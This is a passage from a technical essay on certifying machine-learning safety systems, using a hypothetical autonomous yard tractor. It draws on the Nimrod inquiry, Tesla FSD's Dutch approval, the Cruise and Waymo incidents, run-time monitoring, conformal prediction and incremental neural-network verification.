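On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. In the aircraft's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems had listed this type of fire as a hazard but judged it improbable.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, but that the Nimrod's had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE Systems presented the work as finished without making clear to the customer that about 40% of the hazards were still open and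 another 30% unclassified.

The project also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports, so nobody had carried out an independent review.

The tractor's applicant could make the same mistake by arguing that a collision was improbable because its older tractors had never hit anyone. A certifier can test for this by asking the team what it would have done if the analysis had come out badly, and whether any result made it change the design. If none did, the team may have been lucky, or it may never have used the analysis to look for problems. Haddon-Cave also recommended much shorter safety cases, because people who operate a machine will not read thousands of pages.

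### How many flaws do reviewers find?

Very few experiments have tested how well people review assurance cases. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in real safety arguments, which shows that such flaws get into finished work, but their findings don't show what proportion a competent reviewer would catch. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in realistic cases and count how many the reviewers find.

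Software inspectors have a rough way to estimate what they missed, which certifiers could borrow. Suppose two people review the tractor's case separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so perhaps that reviewer finds half of all flaws, which would put the total at:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 flaws, which leaves about four still to be found (all figures are illustrative). This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are so subtle that both reviewers are likely to miss them, the real number remaining is higher.

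Language models could make a second review much less work. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) rewrote established review criteria as formal rules and used them to prompt language models to review cases in Goal Structuring Notation. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) cites their observation that such reviews are often vague because the model has no access to the technical documents behind the case.

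Ikhwantri and colleagues addressed a narrower task in cybersecurity. They had a language model search a company's documents and write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitor. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in those cases, 49 had no link to a document, and those missing links could help a reviewer find gaps. They then used an independent auditor's records to test whether a small language model could tell if a piece of text supported a claim, and the model was right 88% of the time.

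The two versions of the test had only 24 and 30 examples. An accuracy of 88% matches 21 correct answers out of 24. That is an error rate of about 12%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 32% from sampling error alone. The researchers chose small models that could run on the company's own computers, so larger ones might do better. But the test covered only whether the text supports the claim, not whether the text is true. A model could approve the sentence "a second team checked the labels" even if no one had checked them.

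For now, a certifier can use a language model to suggest defeaters and have a person check each one. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, but a more serious risk is that the person stops looking for flaws once the model has finished. If the applicant wrote the case with the same model, it may overlook the same gaps when the certifier uses it. Researchers still need to establish how often human reviewers, language models and the two together miss a serious flaw in a case for a learned component. Without those rates, nobody can calculate how much a favourable review should reduce the estimated risk.

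### The dispute over Tesla's evidence

Outsiders usually cannot check a certifier's work, because the assurance case contains commercial secrets. One consequence is a dispute in Europe over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved in April 2026. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches. RDW emphasises that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Because the system is driver assistance, its approval does not show that the car could drive safely without a person.

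RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the authority's reasons for approving the system. Over more than 18 months, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and checked how Tesla had collected its data. RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. It now requires monthly instead of yearly reports, and says it cannot publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive for manufacturers.

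The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wants to see the evidence behind the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asks whether the system is safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires, how well it detects an inattentive driver, and whether RDW tested it at night. In a June letter, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged ministers in other countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered such questions in public. It added that it does not oppose the technology in principle.

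Reporters then obtained emails between Tesla and RDW. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort. When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.

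Five regulation experts who read the emails questioned RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently" and that contact with them is routine. Seven traffic safety researchers found that Tesla's European study covered too few miles to compare crash rates and relied on substitute measures such as horn use.

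The researchers' criticism applies to Tesla's study and does not refute RDW's conclusion, which RDW says also rests on its own tests. The emails do not show that the system is unsafe either. But RDW has not published its pass criteria or detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was thorough. RDW does report 24 million kilometres driven in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", but does not say what counts as relevant. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, that is only about 5% of the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the American rate. The incident record also reflects the drivers' attention, not only the system's performance.

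After pressure from authorities in France, Germany and elsewhere, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and reduced the amount by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. France announced on 4 December that it would support EU-wide approval in a vote due on 15 December. A rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted.

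RDW has good reason to protect Tesla's software and network weights, but much less reason to withhold the criteria for passing and the number of failures. Competitors could learn little from these about how to build the system, but other authorities and the public could use them to judge the decision. The tractor's notified body could ask the applicant to agree to disclose both before the review starts. A single page could list the ODD, the number of test encounters, the misses for each group of people and the conditions of approval, so that the yard's workers would know what risk the certifier had accepted on their behalf.

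## Monitoring the system in service

Approval depends on evidence the applicant gathered before the tractor began work, so somebody has to check that it still applies. The tractor must detect an image that its network is likely to misjudge and respond without help, all within a fraction of a second. The applicant must notice over months if the network misses more people than the assurance case allows, or if the yard no longer resembles the recordings.

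### What to check in each picture

A run-time monitor can examine what goes into a network, what comes out, or how confident the network is. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper covers all three in objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08. For the tractor, they might lead to these functions:

| Objective | What the applicant must provide | In the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | A score for each detected person |
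| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Limits on brightness, contrast and blur; a running count of dark or rainy pictures |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | An alarm if a person appears to jump 4 metres between two pictures |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays within the specified level | An alarm if a person's score hovers near the detection threshold |
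| EXP-08 | A record of the results of the last three checks | Alarms stored with the pictures |

EXP-05 combines a check that needs only one picture, such as whether the camera's view is too dark, with a check for a change in distribution, which needs many. If rain made up 1% of the approved conditions but 20% of last month's pictures (illustrative figures), each picture could be within its limits while the average miss rate rose well above the approved figure. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee on new data requires checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development.

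The checks on outputs and confidence cannot catch the network's failure to detect a worker. A program can flag a detected worker whose position jumps 4 metres in a tenth of a second, but a worker the network never detects produces no output to check.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned controllers, points out that detecting uncertainty helps only if a later part of the system acts on it. A pilot might react to a low-confidence warning, but the tractor has no driver, so the applicant has to specify an automatic response to each alarm.

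### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

The limits in an ODD cover only properties that somebody chose to measure. Engineers therefore add a detector for inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways (*out-of-distribution detection*). Some detectors compare the network's internal activity with the activity that the training pictures produced, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Others use the network's confidence, on the theory that it will be lower for unfamiliar pictures.

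Every such detector trades false alarms against misses. In 2018 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested the confidence method on a network that classified small pictures. When they set the threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures caused a false alarm, the method missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their improved version, ODIN, reduced this to 4.3%. The unfamiliar pictures came from different collections, which makes them easier to recognise than an ordinary yard scene with one unusual posture in it. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, found no method that was best on every data set, and detectors did worse when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the familiar ones.

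A false alarm rate of 5% would make the tractor useless, because at ten pictures a second the detector would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the tractor stopped only after three alarms in a row and the errors were independent, it would still make four or five needless stops an hour and would travel another 0.8 metres while waiting for the second and third alarms (illustrative). The applicant can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more unfamiliar pictures.

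Another approach is to train a model that estimates how probable each picture is. Such models can fail badly. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of pictures they were trained on.

The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. SMIRK missed more pedestrians because its monitor discarded detections that looked unfamiliar. The tractor should instead brake for an unfamiliar shape in its path.

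### Calibration and conformal prediction

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are real people. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks tend to be overconfident. They corrected much of the error by dividing the network's raw output z by a constant T, the *temperature*, before converting it to a score. For a yes-or-no detection, the formula is:

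score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If z is 3, the uncorrected score is 0.95, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.82. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits their validation data, so the correction may not hold in other conditions. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration generally got worse as they distorted the test images more.

The conformal method that bounded the faithfulness of heatmaps can also bound the errors in the positions that the network reports, which is called *conformal prediction*. The applicant sorts the errors from n independent approaches and, for a margin that should hold with probability 1 − α, takes the k-th smallest, where k is:

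(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

In an illustrative case with 199 approaches and α = 0.05, k is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the braking program treats each person as if they could be anywhere within 0.4 metres of the reported position. The next person the network reports will be inside that circle with at least 95% probability. This *coverage guarantee* requires only that the new approach is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all 200 were equally likely to have occurred in any order.

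The 95% is an average over all the sets of recordings that the applicant might have made. With 199 approaches, the coverage for one set could easily be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. As with the heatmaps, the 95% is also an average over people, so the circle might always miss mechanics even if it contains all the other workers. A stricter margin needs more data. For 99.9% coverage, the applicant needs at least 999 approaches, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error recorded.

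Bad weather can invalidate the guarantee. If the applicant recorded only on dry days and rain makes the errors larger, the circle might contain only 70% of people on a wet day (an illustrative figure). The calculation cannot reveal this because it uses only those recordings. Coverage can also decline gradually, as it did in the Telegram experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues.

Statisticians have developed two main remedies. One gives more weight to recordings that resemble the current conditions, but the applicant must have such recordings and know how much more common those conditions have become. The other widens the margin after each error and narrows it after each success, but this requires knowing where a person really stood, and the tractor rarely has that information. For a yard, separate margins for dry and wet weather may be more practical. Zheng and colleagues describe a contract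 between a learned component and the software that uses it, with margins that depend on the situation. They also want the component to report "unknown" when the contract's assumptions fail, so that the software does not treat a doubtful position as fact.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks that a simple, verified controller could still take over safely. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover. Zheng and colleagues use this design as the run-time part of their framework for machines with large learned models.

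The tractor already has most of what it needs to keep working when low sun dazzles the camera. A simple controller could limit the speed to 10 km/h and rely on the scanner, because ordinary braking at that speed stops the tractor within 2.8 metres, inside the scanner's 3-metre zone. Slowing to 10 km/h from 15 km/h takes about 3.7 metres, including the reaction time, and over that distance the tractor would depend on its emergency brake (illustrative).

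This protects people only if the monitor switches to the fallback when it should. A monitor that checks only the network's detections will not switch for a person the network has missed. The fallback can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can cause harm when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Slowing down and relying on the scanner would be a poor response to heavy rain if the rain also disrupts its laser.

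### When both defences fail together

The tractor's risk calculation assumed that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the network has missed someone. Heavy rain could make that assumption false.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 takes place in heavy rain, where the network misses one person in ten and the scanner fails one time in five. In other conditions the scanner fails one time in 100. Heavy rain is so rare that the scanner's overall failure rate is still about one in 100, but it accounts for 10% of the network's misses. Given a miss, the scanner's failure rate is therefore:

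0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

The tractor would have 2.9 serious collisions per million hours, 2.9 times the target (all figures are illustrative). Separate tests of the network and the scanner could measure both overall failure rates correctly without revealing the excess collision rate.

Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle. Redundant hardware can have hidden connections too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power among the things that supposedly separate components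 may share.

A rain sensor that stops the tractor could bring the risk back to the target. Of the 2.9 collisions per million hours, 2 happen in heavy rain and 0.9 in other conditions, so the sensor may fail to respond to at most 5% of heavy rain:

0.9 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.0

The applicant can test this with hoses. If the sensor responds in each of 59 independent trials, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that it responds at least 95% of the time.

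Credit for a detector of unfamiliar pictures is much harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that such a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar pictures in a test set but responds in only 30% of the encounters where the network misses a mechanic, because most misses occur in otherwise ordinary scenes. It would then prevent only 30% of the misses. To measure that 30%, the applicant needs a collection of real misses, and a network that meets its target produces only one per 1,000 encounters.

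No accepted method establishes what share of a network's misses a detector of unfamiliar inputs will catch in conditions nobody has recorded. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in several general settings no learning method can guarantee a good detector, although it becomes possible under additional assumptions. A solution would need assumptions that a certifier could check in a real yard. Until then, a certifier can accept the detector as an extra precaution but should not count it as reducing the calculated risk.

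### Indicators for the fleet

UL 4600 calls for applicants to define *safety performance indicators* to monitor after approval. Each is a measured quantity linked to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that, if crossed, shows the claim may be false. The mechanics' share of encounters is an indicator because the tractor's safety case claims that the recordings match the people in the yard. The number of trailers moved per day is not an indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. EASA similarly expects applicants to check whether a system's inputs drift from the ODD assumptions.

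Serious collisions are the most direct indicator of risk, but they are too rare to give a timely warning. If an operator expects ten events of some kind in a given period, chance alone will produce 16 or more in about 5% of such periods. If the true rate has doubled, there will be 16 or more in about 84% of them. An operator therefore has to wait roughly as long as it would normally take for ten events to occur before it can reliably notice that the rate has doubled. For twenty tractors that together run 100,000 hours a year, the wait varies enormously (all figures are illustrative):

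| Event | Normal rate | Time in which ten are expected |
|---|---|---|
| The network first detects a person less than 8 metres away | 1 per 200 hours | One week |
| The scanner stops the tractor for a person the network missed | 1 per 10,000 hours | One year |
| Serious collision | 1 per million hours | 100 years |

With a single tractor, these times become about five months, 20 years and 2,000 years.

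Late detections are a useful precursor only if they become more common when the risk rises. If a rebuilt dock hid people until they were close, late detections and collisions would probably both increase. But if more mechanics worked lying under trailers, where the network doesn't detect them at all, collisions could increase without any change in late detections. The applicant should therefore count the scanner's stops too, and have someone watch the recording of each stop to see whether it was caused by a person or a pallet.

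Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A weekly check with a threshold of 16 late detections would give two or three a year. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce this to one every five or six years. The check would then miss a doubled rate in almost half the weeks, but would probably detect a lasting increase within three weeks.

The tractor's log may show nothing when the tractor fails to detect a worker who then steps aside, so the operator also needs to give people in the yard an easy way to report near misses, and should not punish anyone for using it.

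### Connecting the data to the safety case

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which are updated continually with data from operation. This involves identifying the main sources of doubt in the case, monitoring data about them, analysing how the data affect confidence, and responding by changing the system or the case. Denney, Pai and other colleagues later applied the idea to an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. A statistical model updates the confidence that the aircraft will stay close enough to the line, so that the aircraft can slow down or stop if confidence falls too low.

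If the share of mechanics in the yard were unusually high, the dynamic case could automatically mark the claim about the recordings as unsupported and reduce the speed limit to 10 km/h. Automatic changes should only make the limits stricter. If a run of good results could raise the speed limit above 15 km/h, the tractor would soon operate in conditions the notified body had never approved. A dynamic case also responds only to doubts that somebody has arranged to measure. If workers stopped wearing yellow vests, the case would not change unless one of its indicators covered clothing.

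### Cruise and the missing disclosure

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, then dragged her underneath it as it pulled over. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), pulling over was a safety measure meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, but the car had not detected the person beneath it.

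*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the car's software had lost track of the pedestrian after the first vehicle hit her. When the car began to pull over, the software also no longer took into account that the car had probably just run someone over, although her legs were partly visible to one camera. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving again after it hit a pedestrian. The tractor should follow the same rule after any contact or emergency stop.

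Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October and did not disclose that the car had pulled over after the impact. In its later suspension order, the DMV wrote that this omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles' safety and put the public at risk.

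On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing immediately and indefinitely, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, two months after authorising the service. Cruise halted its road operations, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Outside investigators hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Better detection would have reduced the pedestrian's injuries, but Cruise lost its permits partly because it withheld information its staff already had.

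### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo describes the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

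Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved off.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent fix on 30 October, and all affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case.

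Outsiders had also noticed the problem. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September, and that a media report prompted NHTSA's investigation in October. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had complied and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

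Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 related citations and no collisions. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes the company as saying that the November updates had already meaningfully improved performance.

The incidents continued, and at least one had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and rightly asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

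In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

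Outsiders cannot tell from this how well the fix worked. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after. Most incidents would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. School districts were also watching more closely by then, which could have raised the later count. A better indicator would be illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, calculated separately for each software version and cause. Even a much lower rate might not satisfy NHTSA, because the recall was supposed to correct the behaviour, not just make it less common.

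Federal law does not require prior approval, so NHTSA had none to withdraw, and Waymo continued to carry passengers. In other cases the company has narrowed its operating conditions while it worked on a remedy. After problems at construction zones, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). When it emerged that Waymo's software could drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026). The Austin school district asked for the cars to be kept off the road at certain times, which would have been a similar restriction.

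The tractor's applicant and notified body can agree on such restrictions before approval. For example, the speed limit could drop to 10 km/h immediately after two confirmed network misses in one month, even if the cause is unknown. A single tractor at the approved miss rate would reach that threshold by chance less than once in 1,000 months (illustrative), so the rule would rarely interrupt work without good reason.

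## Reapproving the system after a change

A lower speed limit after a run of misses reduces the danger, but the applicant still has to correct the fault, usually by retraining the network. The corrected tractor then differs from the one the notified body approved. If the applicant had to repeat every test, it might delay the improvement for a year, leaving people in the yard exposed to a known fault. *Incremental assurance* means extending or repairing an accepted assurance case after a change without rebuilding all of it. The hard part is deciding which existing evidence still applies to the changed system.

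### What each change invalidates

The answer depends on the change. For the tractor, it might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Brake tests; the survey of the yard; labels | Miss rates for every group; robustness proofs; heatmaps; monitor thresholds; tests of the installed version |
| New computer | Results for the data and the trained network | Timing; agreement between the trained and installed versions |
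| New camera | Brake tests; the survey of the yard | The recordings and every result that depends on them |
| Wider ODD, such as snow | Results for the old conditions | Hazard analysis, braking, scanner tests, recordings and miss rates for the new conditions |
| Learning in service | Results for parts that the learning cannot alter | Everything about the network, after each change |

A system that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to test. Twenty tractors that each learned from their own surroundings would soon have twenty different networks, and each network would need its own 2,995 encounters without a miss. A tractor that used its own detections as labels would also never learn about the people it missed. One solution is to let only a small part of the system, such as a brightness correction, change within fixed limits, and to test the system across the whole permitted range.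 Otherwise the applicant has to retrain in the office, as it does with the frozen detector.

### From the change request to the release

An applicant can handle the other changes in six steps:

1. Classify the change by its possible effect on safety, not by its size. Raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 alters a single number, but it could cause more misses than replacing the whole computer.
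2. Trace the affected claims. If every test report lists the versions of the network, software and camera, a simple search finds the reports that the change touches.
3. Decide which evidence still holds. For each report, an engineer asks whether the result could have been different with the change in place. The length of a braking test does not depend on the network's weights, but the miss rate does.
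4. Renew the rest. This takes fresh recordings, because the misses that prompted the retraining are now in the training data.
5. Release the new version in stages, with a result agreed in advance that would stop the release.
6. Keep a way back to the old version.

The second step can fail even in a careful company. Waymo's release changed the prediction software, but the school bus fault appeared in an existing feature, so a search for edited code would not have led straight to it.

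For the fifth step, the applicant can first run the new network in *shadow mode*, in which it processes the camera's pictures while the old network still controls the tractor. If twenty tractors meet about 770 people in four weeks, this would almost certainly reveal a network that newly missed one person in 100, but would have only about an even chance of revealing one that newly missed one in 1,000 (all figures are illustrative). Shadow mode therefore catches gross mistakes but cannot replace the test. After shadow mode, the new network might control one tractor for a month before the others receive it.

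To go back to the old network, the applicant also has to restore its monitor thresholds and position margins, so all of these have to be stored as a set. The old network still has the fault that led to the retraining. If the yard has changed since then, the old evidence may no longer apply, and stopping the tractors could be safer.

### Modules and contracts

An applicant can prepare for changes by dividing the assurance case into modules, each with its own argument, and linking them with contracts that match one module's guarantees to the next one's assumptions. The tractor's braking module relies on the network's guarantee to detect people before the tractor comes within 6 metres of them. The network's module assumes that the camera's pictures stay within certain limits of brightness and blur.

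If the applicant fits different brake pads and the tractor still stops within 5.6 metres, nobody has to reopen the network's module. Replacing the computer can be just as simple. Suppose, for illustration, that the applicant runs all 5,000 recorded approaches on both computers, the scores never differ by more than 0.001, and no score is within 0.001 of the detection threshold. Both computers then make the same detections in the test, so the old count of misses still holds, provided that the new computer is fast enough.

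Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning such contracts and updating them as the model, the training data, the operational domain and the evidence from service change. Otherwise a contract may describe a network that the system no longer uses.

Software can do some of the tracing. In 2022 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues published a partly automated method for analysing how changes affect safety arguments about machine learning, mainly arguments that the data are sufficient. When an engineer changes the description of the inputs, for example by adding snow, the tool identifies the affected data sets and performance requirements and recommends what to do about them. They demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. Lee and colleagues go further and propose software that updates the safety case after every round of design or testing, so that each risk stays linked to its controls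 and latest results.

These tools find claims that need attention, but an engineer still has to judge whether the old evidence is good enough. The tools help least with the most common change, in which the applicant retrains the network without changing the ODD, because the new weights are linked to nearly every result in the network's module.

### A better network in a worse system

Even if the damage stayed inside that module, the applicant would have to renew a lot. But retraining can also upset parts of the system that nobody touched. In an earlier example, a program that follows each person between pictures recovered three of the network's four misses in 1,000. Suppose retraining reduces the network's own misses to three in 1,000, but these misses last longer, so the tracking program recovers only half of them:

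0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015

The system has become worse even though the network has improved (all figures are illustrative), a problem that D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". A contract would prevent the decline only if it also limited how long a miss may last, and an engineer writing the first contract may not know that the tracking program depends on the length of a miss.

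A new network can also make new errors even when its average performance improves. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues studied *negative flips*, inputs that an old classifier gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They proposed a training method that discourages negative flips as well as errors. The tractor's applicant could use such a method so that the new network misses fewer of the people the old one detected, but would still have to measure how many of them it misses.

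### Reusing proofs

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN that records how a verifier split the old network's proof into smaller cases. IVAN removes the splits that helped little and starts the new proof from the cases that remain. Reusing the splits saves the applicant time, and the standard of proof is no lower because IVAN checks every remaining case again on the new network.

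On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for small image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, a proof that had taken 76 seconds took less than 2. The new networks differed from the old ones only in storing their weights with fewer digits. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 10%, reuse was slower than starting from scratch on four of five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. The method also requires both networks to have the same architecture.

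A later tool, described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It finds violations faster than IVAN but takes about as long when the property is true. Zhang and colleagues also tested how similar the original and changed networks must be for reusing the earlier verification to save time. On two image classifiers, reuse made verification roughly two to three times faster with up to 3% of the weights removed. With 7% removed, it was about 14 times slower than a fresh start on one network and 8 times slower on the other. But reuse still saved time on two smaller networks for handwritten digits with 12% of their weights removed. No single percentage therefore marks the limit, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to measure similarity to future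 work.

The tractor's applicant should not expect much from these speed-ups. The largest network in either study had fewer than 10,000 neurons, and the reported changes were compression and random noise, not retraining on new pictures. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) warns that many old results cannot be reused when a modification essentially changes the network's behaviour, which is often the purpose of retraining. Reuse is better suited to widening the ODD, because the network stays the same and only the range of inputs grows. For that situation, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out and sets conditions under which they can also be ruled out for a related question about the same network.

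Another approach is to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. Two networks f₁ and f₂ are *ε-equivalent* on a set of inputs X if:

for every x in X, ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one computes 2.01x, where x is between 0 and 10. A verifier that analyzes them separately finds output ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 20.1, so it can only show that the outputs differ by at most 20.1. *Differential verification* tracks the difference, 0.01x, directly and shows that it is at most 0.1.

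Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, applied this idea to pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN. Their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. But the differential method did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class, and they argue that no version of it would. They therefore suggest a weaker property that depends on the network's confidence. Their tool can prove this property over large parts of the input space.

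Equivalence is the right goal for a new computer or a compressed network. It suits retraining less well, because the applicant wants the new network to behave differently when a hooded raincoat is in view. A network proven equivalent would also repeat any mistakes the old one made, such as reporting a path as empty when a mechanic is in it.

### When "no worse than before" is too optimistic

Evidence from operating an old system is harder to carry over to a new one than a proof is. In 2020 Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues examined what an assessor can conclude about a system that replaces an older one and is probably better. They found that even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as reliable, using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can lead to overconfidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*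 lists this work among the conservative Bayesian methods, together with the related case of a system that moves to a new environment.

An example shows why. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old network missed one person in 10,000 and thinks that otherwise it missed one in 100. The assessor is certain that retraining did no harm and keeps these figures for the new network. After 500 encounters without a miss, the probability that the network is a bad one appears to be:

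0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 0.0008

But retraining may have improved a bad network to one miss in 500, which is still twice the limit. Such a network is much more likely to get through the test:

0.1 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 0.04

The remaining doubt is about 50 times as large, even though the network is better (all figures are illustrative). A partial improvement removes the obvious failures that a short test would have caught, and an assessor can rarely be certain that retraining did no harm.

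### Comparing both networks on the same encounters

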